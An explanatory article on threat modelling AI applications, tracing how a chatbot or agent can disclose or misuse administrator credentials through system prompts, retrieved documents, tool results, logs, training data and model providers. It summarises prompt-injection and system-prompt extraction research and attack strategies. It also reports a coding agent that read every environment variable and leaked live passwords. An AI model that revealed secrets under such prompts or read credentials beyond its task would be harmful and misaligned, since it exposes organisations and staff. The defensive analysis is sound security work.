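# Threat modelling AI systems as attack vectors: how prompts can expose administrator credentials, and how organisations defend against it

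## Threat modelling and what a language model changes

Threat modelling means working out how somebody could abuse a system and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes live. Engineers at Microsoft were writing about it by 1999. It now has to cover large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Organisations connect these models to ticket queues, file stores and administrative tools, so a message to the model can trigger actions in those systems or extract secrets from them.

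In a typical case, a company gives its staff a chatbot for IT problems. The chatbot can search the support wiki, read tickets and reset passwords. To make the resets work, somebody has pasted an administrator's password into the chatbot's standing instructions, along with a line telling it never to reveal the password. An employee, or a stranger using an employee's account, types a message that gets the model to disregard that line, and the chatbot reveals the password.

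*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), by David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group, uses nearly the same example, in which a chatbot's instructions contain a password and an order to keep it secret, and a user cancels that order with one message. The example is illustrative, and the crudest version of this attack works less well now. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, rates most vendors' products as quite resilient to attempts to extract their instructions. It also warns that internal systems are open to attack as well as public chatbots.

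If the chatbot prints the password, that is disclosure, and the attacker can use the password anywhere that accepts it. The attacker could instead ask the chatbot to reset the finance director's password. If the chatbot complies, using its own privileged account, that is misuse, and the attacker never needs to see a credential. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate rights induces it to use them.

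### The four questions

Most modern threat modelling hangs on four plain questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014, and fifteen practitioners including Shostack later adopted it, with one change, in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*

The first question is "What are we working on?" For the staff chatbot, the answer is a diagram of the employee's browser, the chat software, the model, the wiki, the ticket queue and the reset tool, with arrows showing what passes between them. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that asking "what are we building?" can lead a team to reopen everything it has already built, which is expensive and starts arguments, while "working on" keeps attention on the part that is changing anyway.

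The next question is "What can go wrong?" The chatbot might print the password, reset the wrong person's account, or follow instructions planted in a ticket. Threat catalogues such as STRIDE help people think of more possibilities. Shostack worded the question without jargon so that executives could answer it too, since they often know which losses would hurt but not how they could happen technically.

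Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* lists four answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?": make the threat harder to carry out, remove the feature that creates it, hand the problem to someone else, or accept it. In the chatbot's case, taking the password out of the instructions removes one threat completely, while having a second person approve every administrator reset only makes another threat harder.

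Shostack's last question is whether we did a good job, which the Manifesto changes to whether we did a good *enough* job. The new wording suits organisations that are just starting, though Shostack objects that it is hard to say what "enough" would be. The objection has some force for language models. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns operators that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after they apply controls. This is usually called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

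Guidance differs on who should do threat modelling. The Manifesto says everyone should. The Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, which guides UK departments, calls it a highly technical activity for cyber security specialists, with input from the team building the service. For the chatbot, the team's input may matter more than the specialists' expertise. The developer who pasted the password is probably the person who knows about it, and a specialist working from an architecture diagram could easily miss it.

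There is less disagreement about how often to do threat modelling. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to do it whenever they add or update a setting, at any stage of the system's life. *Threat Modelling*, the in-house guidance of the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), recommends a review every two months and suggests new sessions every year or before a significant change in architecture. Giving the chatbot another tool would surely count as such a change.

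### Assets, attackers, vectors and boundaries

An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as the administrator's password, the staff records or the ability to reset accounts. An attacker, or threat actor, is anyone who wants to get at it. Some security people use "threat" to mean the attacker and others use it to mean the harmful action, which is how it is used here.

An attack vector is a route by which an attacker reaches a system or its data, and the attack surface is the full set of these routes. The chat box is an obvious vector, but the ticket queue is also one, because anyone who can file a ticket can add text to the model's input.

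A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI systems, draws typical boundaries for a model that users reach through a browser. The user's side is low-trust, the programming interface that checks logins and permissions is medium-trust, and the database and model behind it are high-trust because the organisation controls them. The model's placement is more debatable than the user's or the interface's, and depends on what the model takes in.

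### What is inside an AI application

The model itself receives text and produces text, though many models handle images and sound too. Everything else that makes a chatbot useful is ordinary software around the model.

The operator, here the company, writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. The system prompt, the conversation so far and whatever else the software adds make up the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces an answer. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems, write the context as

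C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is data, such as documents, web pages and the results of earlier actions. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as material to work on.

Some of d comes from retrieval, in which the software searches a document store for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context. This lets a model answer questions about a company's wiki that was not in its training data. Most of the rest of d comes from tools, which are functions outside the model that the surrounding software can run when the model outputs a request.

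Suppose an employee types that they are locked out. The software sends the model the system prompt, the message and a wiki page about lockouts. The model outputs a structured request to run the reset tool on a named account. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, and the model produces the reply that the employee reads. A system that repeats this loop over several steps to finish a task is an agent.

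Vendors intend some parts of the context to outrank others. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents as a ranking that puts the operator's prompt above the user's message and gives no authority to retrieved documents, uploaded files or tool results. Attacks on the context can work because a model learns this ranking in training and nothing in the text enforces it.

### Credentials, and why the administrator's matters most

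A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access. The kinds differ mainly in how long a stolen copy stays useful.

| Credential | What it is | How long a stolen copy works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password | A secret that a person types to log in | Until someone changes it, unless a second login check stops the thief |
| API key | A string that one program sends to another to identify itself | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
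| Session token | A temporary key that a system issues after login | Until the session ends |
| Private key | A file that proves identity, for example when administrators manage servers remotely | Until someone removes the matching public key from the servers |

Any of these can belong to a person or to a service account, which is an account that software uses. The chatbot's reset tool runs under a service account. These accounts often have broad and lasting rights because the people who set them up wanted the software to keep working.

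Unlike an ordinary employee's password, an administrator's password opens other people's mail and files, and usually lets its holder create accounts and change permissions. The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, a worked example for UK departments, lists 14 things that could go wrong with a fictional grants service. They include users making themselves system administrators, and attackers stealing database records, redirecting grant money to another bank account, and wiping logs to cover their tracks. An attacker with the right administrator's password might manage most of these in an afternoon, including wiping the logs, which would make the rest hard to investigate.

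In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, Sotiropoulos warns that the accounts an organisation gives an AI system call for "extreme care", because the system's actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may coerce it. The guide calls for least privilege, meaning that each component gets only the access its task requires.

### A model as asset, control and route of attack

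Brauchler's paper starts from the observation that a model can occupy three positions in a threat model, and the staff chatbot occupies all three.

A language model is an asset, or at least contains assets. Brauchler counts as assets the secrets in its training data and prompt, its structure, the interfaces it can call and the expensive computers it runs on.

The model is also a control, meaning something that enforces a security rule. The company probably never decided to use it as one, but the line telling the chatbot to keep the password secret makes the model the only thing preventing the employee from seeing it. Brauchler thinks relying on a model this way is generally a mistake, because its behaviour is probabilistic, and wants ordinary access controls to guard records instead. Models can still have a role in some important decisions. In Brauchler's factory example, a model decides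 when to halt a production line for safety, and the remedy is to keep the model and add fixed checks for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous.

The model is also a route of attack, and Brauchler says that designers should treat language models as potential threat actors. The label is slightly odd, since the model in the password case does not intend to harm the company, but it leads to a usable rule. A model should never have access to anything that designers would withhold from the people who can influence its input. The company would not give every employee the administrator's password, so its chatbot should not have it either.

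By the same rule, the diagram should show a trust boundary around the model, with checks on whatever crosses it. No Starch Press puts the model in the high-trust zone because the organisation controls it. That looks wrong for the staff chatbot. The company may own the server, but employees and anyone who can file a ticket write part of the model's input, so controlling the server is no reason to trust the model's output.

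Brauchler admits that this makes a model less useful. The safest model only receives and returns text, with no access to data and no power to act, but few organisations will settle for that. The staff chatbot is useful because it can access data and take actions.

People disagree about how much of this is new. *AI Insights* calls prompt-based risks fundamentally different from traditional ones. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that AI complicates all four questions, because older methods assumed that software behaves the same way every time. Brauchler concludes that these systems need trust boundaries and the familiar controls, but not necessarily novel security practices.

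Brauchler seems closer to the truth on the first three questions, and even the Infosecurity article keeps all four and attaches newer frameworks to each. A language model makes a large difference to the fourth. Developers can defend against SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query, with a standard coding technique that keeps commands and data apart. But a chatbot that refuses a request fifty times in testing may still comply the next time. According to the Infosecurity article, assurance here can only be statistical, which is uncomfortable when an administrator's password is at stake.

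### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks on models, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Roughly, prompt injection makes a model act against the instructions of whoever deployed it or is using it, while jailbreaking makes it break the safety rules its developer trained into it.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections most carefully. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its method, which is to override a trusted instruction with the attacker's text. A user who extracts a confidential system prompt has therefore carried out an injection without bypassing the model's safety training. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override. One attack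 can also be both. By these definitions, the password theft is an injection because the rule it breaks is the company's own.

An injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the user's message (u in the notation above) and indirect when it is in the data (d). The CSC Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, a government advisory, lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as places where indirect injections can be hidden.

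Other researchers distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the adversary's goal, and adds that a jailbreaker is typically the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive stages of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context and jailbreaking then defeats any boundary that would have blocked them. By that definition, the message that gets past the "never reveal" line arguably involves a jailbreak as well.

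Official usage is even looser. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a post quoted by Professional Security, counts getting a model to generate offensive content as prompt injection, which most researchers would call a jailbreak. Conversely, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) discusses the manipulation of a government chatbot in general under the heading of jailbreaking. *AI Insights* first describes jailbreaking in the usual way, as bypassing a model's ethical constraints, but then says that jailbreaking targets the model's "internal workings" while injection targets its output. This distinction is misleading because a jailbreak also changes the output and does not normally give anyone access to the model's internals.

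Confusing jailbreaks with prompt injection matters to anyone buying or testing a chatbot. Damianakis and Psounis left dedicated jailbreak benchmarks out of their collection of injection attacks because those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, with no operator instructions to override. A model could refuse every request in such a benchmark and still reveal the administrator's password to an employee who worded the request in the right way.

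## Mapping the system and the places where credentials sit

Suppose the company replaces its staff chatbot with a more capable service-desk assistant. Employees email their IT problems to a help address, and each email becomes a ticket. The assistant reads the ticket, searches the internal wiki for instructions and writes back. If someone has forgotten a password, the assistant can reset it through a service account with administrator rights over the directory, the system that holds every staff account. The model runs on an outside provider's servers.

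The system has several credentials besides the obvious one, the service account's, and copies of them tend to spread to places where nobody chose to put them. People usually find these places by drawing a diagram of the system.

### Drawing a data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows where data enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. It has four kinds of element. External entities, drawn as rectangles, are people and systems outside the team's control, such as the employee who sends a ticket. Processes, drawn as circles, are running programs. Data stores, drawn as pairs of parallel lines, hold data, such as a database or a log file. Data flows are arrows labelled with the data they carry. Threat modellers then add dashed lines to mark the trust boundaries.

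The easiest way to start mapping the system is to follow a single request. An employee's email about a lockout arrives in the ticket queue, which is a data store. The request then passes back and forth between two processes, the assistant's software and the model, much as it did in the staff chatbot. The software runs the reset tool, which logs in to the directory with the service account's credential. The software then writes a copy of the conversation to a log.

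Most of these flows cross a trust boundary.

| Flow | What passes | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender to ticket queue | Email text and attachments | From anyone who knows the help address to the company's own records |
| Ticket queue and wiki to the assistant's software | Tickets and wiki pages | From text that many people can write to software that can act |
| Software to model | The whole context | From the company's network to another company's servers |
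| Model to software | A reply, or a request to run a tool | From output that an attacker may have influenced to software with privileges |
| Reset tool to directory | An account name, plus the service account's credential | From ordinary rights to administrator rights |
| Software to log | A copy of the conversation | From the people in the conversation to everyone who can read the log |

The model and the software around it are separate processes, and only the software needs the directory credential. Drawing them as a single circle labelled "AI" would hide this important distinction.

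Once the arrows are drawn, the team can identify the credential each connection needs. The assistant's software has to log in to the mailbox, the wiki, the provider, the directory and probably a logging service. That makes five credentials, not counting any passwords people have pasted where they don't belong.

### Disclosure and misuse

The next step is to establish whether the model can read each credential, which it can if the credential's text appears in its context at any point. Even if the text never appears there, the model may still be able to use the credential indirectly by requesting a tool that logs in with it.

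Disclosure, in which the attacker obtains the credential, is possible only if the model can read the credential or memorised it in training. Misuse is possible even when the model can't read the credential, as long as it has access to a tool that uses it.

The company has to respond differently to disclosure and misuse. After a disclosure, it can change the password so that the stolen copy stops working, though someone still has to find out what the attacker did in the meantime. After misuse, changing the service account's password doesn't help, because the attacker never had the old one and the tool will use the new one. The company has to undo the unwanted resets and close the route that led to them.

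Misuse is also narrower than disclosure, since the attacker can only do what the tool does. A reset tool cannot read the finance director's mail, but an attacker with a stolen administrator's password probably can. Misuse can still lead to disclosure. Suppose the reset tool returns each new temporary password as text so that the assistant can email it to the employee. An attacker could get the assistant to reset the finance director's account, which is misuse, and then to email the attacker the new password, which is disclosure. A tool that sent the new password straight to the phone number on file would keep it out of the assistant's context.

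Attackers can also copy credentials from a log or a provider's server without getting the model to do anything. The table below marks this as ordinary theft, because some of the largest leaks of 2026 happened this way.

| Place | Can the model read the credential? | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Yes, on every call | Disclosure |
| Configuration files and environment variables | Only with a tool that reads files or runs commands | Disclosure with such a tool; theft by anyone who breaks into the machine |
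| Retrieved documents | Yes, when the search returns the page | Disclosure |
| Tool results | Yes, once the software adds them to the context | Disclosure |
| Software that runs the tools | No | Misuse |
| Stored memory | Yes, when the software loads it again | Disclosure, perhaps to a different user |
| Logs | Only with a tool that searches them | Mostly theft |
| Training data | Not as text, though the model may have memorised it | Disclosure, unreliably; theft from the data itself |
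| Model provider or reseller | The provider receives whatever the model can read | Theft |

### Inside the company's own systems

The system prompt is the worst place for a credential, partly because the software sends the prompt with every call to the model. If the service desk handles 500 tickets a day and each takes four calls, a password in the system prompt leaves the company 2,000 times a day.

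Retrieved documents are harder to check because nobody wrote them with a model in mind. An engineer may once have noted the emergency administrator password on a wiki page about server outages. Before the assistant was introduced, an employee had to know that the page existed to find the password. Now a ticket about an outage may be enough for the search to return the page. If the search runs under the assistant's own account, it can also return pages that the ticket's author has no permission to open.

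Tool results can contain credentials by design, as with the temporary password, or by accident. When a program fails to reach a database, its error message sometimes includes the connection string, which contains the server's address, a username and a password. An engineer would use the message to fix the fault, but here the software copies it into the context.

Some assistants also have stored memory, meaning notes the software saves from one conversation and loads into later ones. If an employee types a password into a ticket in March, the software could save it and load it into someone else's conversation in June.

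The service account's own credential normally sits in a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The reset tool reads the credential from there. A model with only the wiki search and the reset tool cannot read the credential, so the threat to plan for is misuse. If someone then adds a tool that runs commands, to diagnose faults on the server, the model may be able to read the credential. That changes the credential's row in the table, even though it is still stored in the same place.

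Attackers who break into the machine can read the file without going through the model. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes a company's requests to several model providers. The attackers ran their own code inside the gateway and searched its environment variables for anything that looked like a secret, including the providers' API keys, the gateway's master key, database connection strings and passwords. Keeping the keys to many services together makes a gateway convenient but also a good target, so it deserves its own circle on the diagram.

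Logs are easy to overlook because people rarely use them until something breaks. *Security Incident Report* (2026), from NEAR AI, which sells access to models that run on its servers, describes an intrusion through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The logs contained API keys belonging to two customers, which the company revoked. The intruder also downloaded chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system. The loss of keys was small, but one of them could easily have been an administrator's.

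### Coding agents that leak credentials by accident

Coding agents have much broader tools than the service-desk assistant, which has a few narrow ones. They can read and edit a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine, and they have leaked credentials even when no attacker was involved.

Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports one such case for TechRadar. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. According to the headline, the agent admitted that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leak included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. An agent's account of its own past actions is weak evidence unless somebody checks it against the logs. TechRadar also tagged the story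 with the name of NordLayer, which sells security software to businesses, so the story probably began as vendor research. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent that needs one setting but has permission to read them all may well do so, which puts every password among them in its context.

There is better evidence for a leak caused by a convenience feature. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and a developer can tell it not to ask again. The agent then saves the approved command in a settings file in the project. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and a developer who publishes the project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, may publish the password too.

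The security firm Apiiro searched public projects for such files. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), it found 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in shared settings files, older versions of projects and transcripts of conversations with agents, for a total of 2,282. Apiiro sells security for coding agents, so it has an interest in the problem. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) counts 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories (projects), including database passwords, API keys and credentials for logging in to servers remotely. In both counts, the secrets were on the public internet because developers had clicked to save time. Neither total shows how often the feature leaks a secret, since that would require knowing how many developers used it safely.

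Other coding tools have sent secrets to their own makers. The technology site Noqta reports that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, was uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage without their consent. A researcher known as cereblab found this by examining the tool's network traffic. The uploads included the full history of changes, files that the developers had never added to the repository, and secrets in plain text. Noqta reports that xAI stopped the uploads on 13 July 2026 and that Musk promised to delete the data, though researchers doubted whether the deletion had happened. In a statement that the programmer Willison quotes on a weblog, xAI said that it had disabled retention by default from 12 July and was deleting what it had kept. A diagram based only on what developers typed into the tool would have missed this flow.

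Besides credentials, agents also publish internal screenshots. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, counts more than 300 affected organisations, and the images include billing records. A screenshot of an administrator's console could be exposed the same way.

### Training data

Much of what developers publish on GitHub ends up in training data, because the people who assemble datasets copy public code and web pages in bulk. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey measured how many working credentials are copied with it. Hugging Face hosts most open training data. The study used TruffleHog, a secret scanner made by Ayrey's company, Truffle Security.

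The team copied the public datasets on the site, about 815,000 repositories holding 187 million files, and unpacked them into text that the scanner could search. Processing finished without problems for about 670,000 repositories. The scanner tested anything that looked like a credential against the service that had issued it, and the team counted only credentials that still worked. To gauge the damage a key could do, the team looked at metadata, such as the size of a database, and did not open the contents.

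Researchers found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. These were under one per cent of the datasets scanned, but they include large collections that developers have used to train well-known open models. The Stack, a collection of public code, and its copies together contained 51,571 live keys. The Dolma datasets from the research institute AllenAI contained 28,110.

Most of these are not administrator credentials. Many of the database logins seem to belong to tutorials and side projects, and the median database of the most common type was only 2.8 megabytes. But 112 of the GitHub tokens had administrative rights over an organisation, and one key gave administrator control over a whole cluster of servers. There were also 8,557 live keys for Google service accounts, the kind the service desk uses for its resets.

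Copying makes the problem much harder to clean up. Ayrey found that 44 per cent of the live credentials were in more than one dataset. One key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation entered a public collection of chat logs and spread from there to 1,131 datasets. An Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company spread in a similar way after somebody pasted their code into a chatbot. Deleting the original leaves the copies in place, so the only real remedy is to revoke the key. Hugging Face already runs Truffle's scanner on new public uploads and emails the owners, but many evidently never act on the warning.

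The study shows what is in the data, but it did not test whether a model trained on that data would output a working key, which is a harder question. An attacker has little reason to try this, because searching a public dataset is easier than extracting a key from a model. The service desk's own tickets pose a more direct risk. If the company trains a model further on ten years of old tickets to teach it the house style, it will also train the model on every password that employees typed into them. The tickets are not public, so a model that has memorised them may be an outsider's easiest way to reach them.

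### Model providers and resellers

The company that runs a model can read everything the model can read. Often more than one company has this access. A router such as OpenRouter accepts requests from customers and passes them to whichever provider runs the chosen model, and some providers pass them on again. Every company along the way can see the full prompt and response, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out.

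The most direct test of what happens to prompts on this journey comes from Dragos, an industrial security firm. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the firm sent two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained canary tokens, which are decoy credentials or links that raise an alert when anyone uses them. Each prompt had unique web links and credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so if somebody tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

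KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the researchers also traced the routes their requests took. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. The team also sent slightly broken requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system, so the layers show the chain of systems.

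Attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. Someone who had just found an administrator's key would probably make the same first moves.

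Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, the customer's privacy settings could hardly have helped. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention, which means the provider should not routinely store a prompt after processing it. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

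On one marketplace, where requests go to the cheapest seller, sellers collected prompts without breaking in, by switching on request logging. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in as root, the administrator account with full control on many servers. The Hacker News also describes a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt. Since a reseller can add to the context as well as read it, a diagram of the system should have arrows in both directions.

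The third group of findings is harder to interpret. The systems of a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. An opened link does not prove that a person read the prompt. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically, and that it had found no sign of prompts reaching third parties. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt to the unnamed lab, somebody posted that prompt's link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

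The stolen keys are stronger evidence than the links, because a key that existed in only one prompt could plausibly turn up in a login attempt only if someone had copied that prompt. Three breaches is a minimum, since a thief who copied prompts but never tried the keys would have set off no alarm. Dragos sells threat detection and supply-chain security, so it gains from alarming results, but OpenRouter had no such motive and still acted on them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) notes that some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems. Neither company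 has named its three providers, and KBY Technologies observes that they may not be the same three.

A leak at Together AI involved several of the places in the table. The company's notice to customers, *Security event*, covers a leak of prompts from June and July 2026, and *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it happened. Together had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private repository on Hugging Face. One of its coding agents then put a credential for that repository into a public project on GitHub. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The download also exposed any administrator passwords in those prompts, and the affected customers had not known that the samples or the repository credential existed.

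Customers may not know which provider they are using. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the AI features of Notion, a popular note-taking product. A Notion user drawing a data flow diagram might well have left out Fireworks AI. The service desk's diagram needs a rectangle for every company that receives its prompts, and asking the provider may be the only way to fill them in. Some rectangles will probably stay blank. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify.

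## How direct prompts extract secrets from a model

The thieves whom Dragos caught had broken into providers' systems or were already selling access to models. An employee who wants the administrator's password from the staff chatbot has a much easier start, because the password is already in the system prompt and the employee can type anything into the chat box.

### Why "never reveal the password" is not access control

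When an employee tries to open a restricted file, the file server checks whether the employee's account is on the list of accounts that may read it. If it is not, the server does not send the file. Pleading, claiming to be the finance director or writing in French makes no difference, because the check does not use anything the employee writes.

The chatbot handles a request for the password quite differently.

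1. The software joins the system prompt, password included, to the employee's message, with markers to show where each part begins.
2. It cuts the result, markers included, into tokens, or fragments of text.
3. The model takes the whole sequence and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

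None of these steps checks who the employee is. The sequence contains the password and the instruction to keep it secret no matter who is asking, and that instruction can only affect the answer by changing the probabilities of the next tokens.

Suppose the password is k tokens long. The probability that the model prints it at a given point in its answer is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ is the probability of the password's first token, given everything in the sequence so far, and each later term is the probability of the next token once the earlier ones are out. The secrecy line pushes p₁ down, probably a very long way in a well-trained model. It may do less to the later terms, because models are good at continuing a string that is already in their context. The employee's message is part of the same sequence, and the right message pushes p₁ back up.

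Engineers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, by separating commands from data, but a language model's input has no such separation. Suppose a staff directory builds its database query by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command. A visitor can type a name followed by another command, and the database runs both. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database has already fixed the meaning of the command, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it looks exactly like a command.

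### The "inherently confusable deputy"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection to SQL injection in December 2025, mainly to warn engineers against relying on the comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that people who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure for prompt injection, and that there may never be one. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* explains that the centre does not disclose most of its staff's surnames.

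David C points out that a database engine already processes commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference. In a language model, by contrast, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but all of these impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't have.

David C would therefore rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". With an ordinary confused deputy, a programmer can make the program check whose request it is carrying out, but a model has no reliable way to make that check. The organisation can limit the damage a confused model could cause, and if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should perhaps not use a language model for the job. David C worries that organisations will learn this slowly. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and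 safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

A model may not need a built-in boundary between its operator's text and a user's if it learns one well enough in training. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues, who found that models often gave a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority, and that training them to rank instructions made them more robust. This is a fair reply to the strongest reading of the NCSC's argument, because predicting one token at a time does not imply that a model cannot learn the distinction. But a learned separation can fail on inputs unlike those in training, and nobody can prove in advance that it won't.

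Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and try to design the surrounding system to limit the harm. David C largely agrees, and recommends two 2025 papers on such designs, one by Debenedetti and colleagues and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. David C also likes a rule from an online discussion, similar to Brauchler's, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. According to The Record, the rule's author thought it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

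The disagreement matters less than it seems for a password in a system prompt. Limiting what the model can do still leaves the password in the model's input, so an organisation can either trust the model's training to protect it or remove it. Researchers have been testing how far that training can be trusted since 2023.

### Early tests

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected attacks through an online game about robbing banks. Each player instructed the model GPT-3.5 Turbo to output "access granted" only when somebody entered the player's secret code. Other players then tried to gain access without seeing the instructions or the code. Many players wrote their code into the instructions, as the person who set up the staff chatbot did with the password.

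The players produced 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Some attacks got the model to reveal the code, which the attacker could then enter, while others got the model to grant access without it. The first kind corresponds closely to disclosure and the second to misuse. Models that resisted one kind tended to resist the other.

Toyer and colleagues sorted a sample of 3,912 successful attacks by strategy, using software that groups texts by the words they share, so the counts are rough. The largest group, with 374 attacks, asked for the secret or ordered the model to grant access. Another 304 began with the same characters repeated many times, which seems to have made the model ignore the instructions that came before. In 221, the attacker had the model start with a set phrase, usually its standard refusal, and then print its instructions.

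The researchers also tested whether labels help. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts text marked as coming from the operator or the user, but changing how the labels were assigned made little difference. Some models wrongly refused people who had the right code. A small Llama model rejected the correct code on the grounds that it would be unethical to judge a person by a password.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used prepared requests instead of human players. They gave 11 models hidden prompts from three collections and sent each model up to 105 requests to repeat its instructions. They counted a prompt as approximately recovered if the best guess contained at least 90 per cent of its tokens in order. By that measure, they recovered 68 per cent of prompts from the most resistant model and 95 per cent from the least resistant. They recovered 86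 per cent from GPT-4, although it receives the operator's text separately from the user's. An attack on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

Most of these prompts were ordinary instructions, such as a request for a haiku, and probably did not tell the model to keep anything secret. Models sometimes invent a plausible prompt when asked for the real one, so Zhang and colleagues compared the answers to many requests and trusted a guess when the answers agreed. The guesses they trusted were right more than 90 per cent of the time for nearly every model they examined. An attacker who extracts a password can check it without this method by trying to log in.

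### Kinds of direct prompt and the assumptions they break

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides 28 extraction techniques into two groups by why they work. Some put the request in a form that the model was not trained to refuse. Others use persuasion to exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its instructions not to disclose information. In practice, attackers combine the two.

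Asking outright still works on some systems. The defender assumes that the model will apply its instruction to keep the password secret to every request that could reveal it, including one that only asks the model to describe how it is set up. Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of the 41 commercial models they tested described their instructions after a single question of this sort. Direct requests for a secret that the operator has told the model to protect now succeed much less often. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) made 160 such requests to eight models from big developers, and none of the models revealed the secret.

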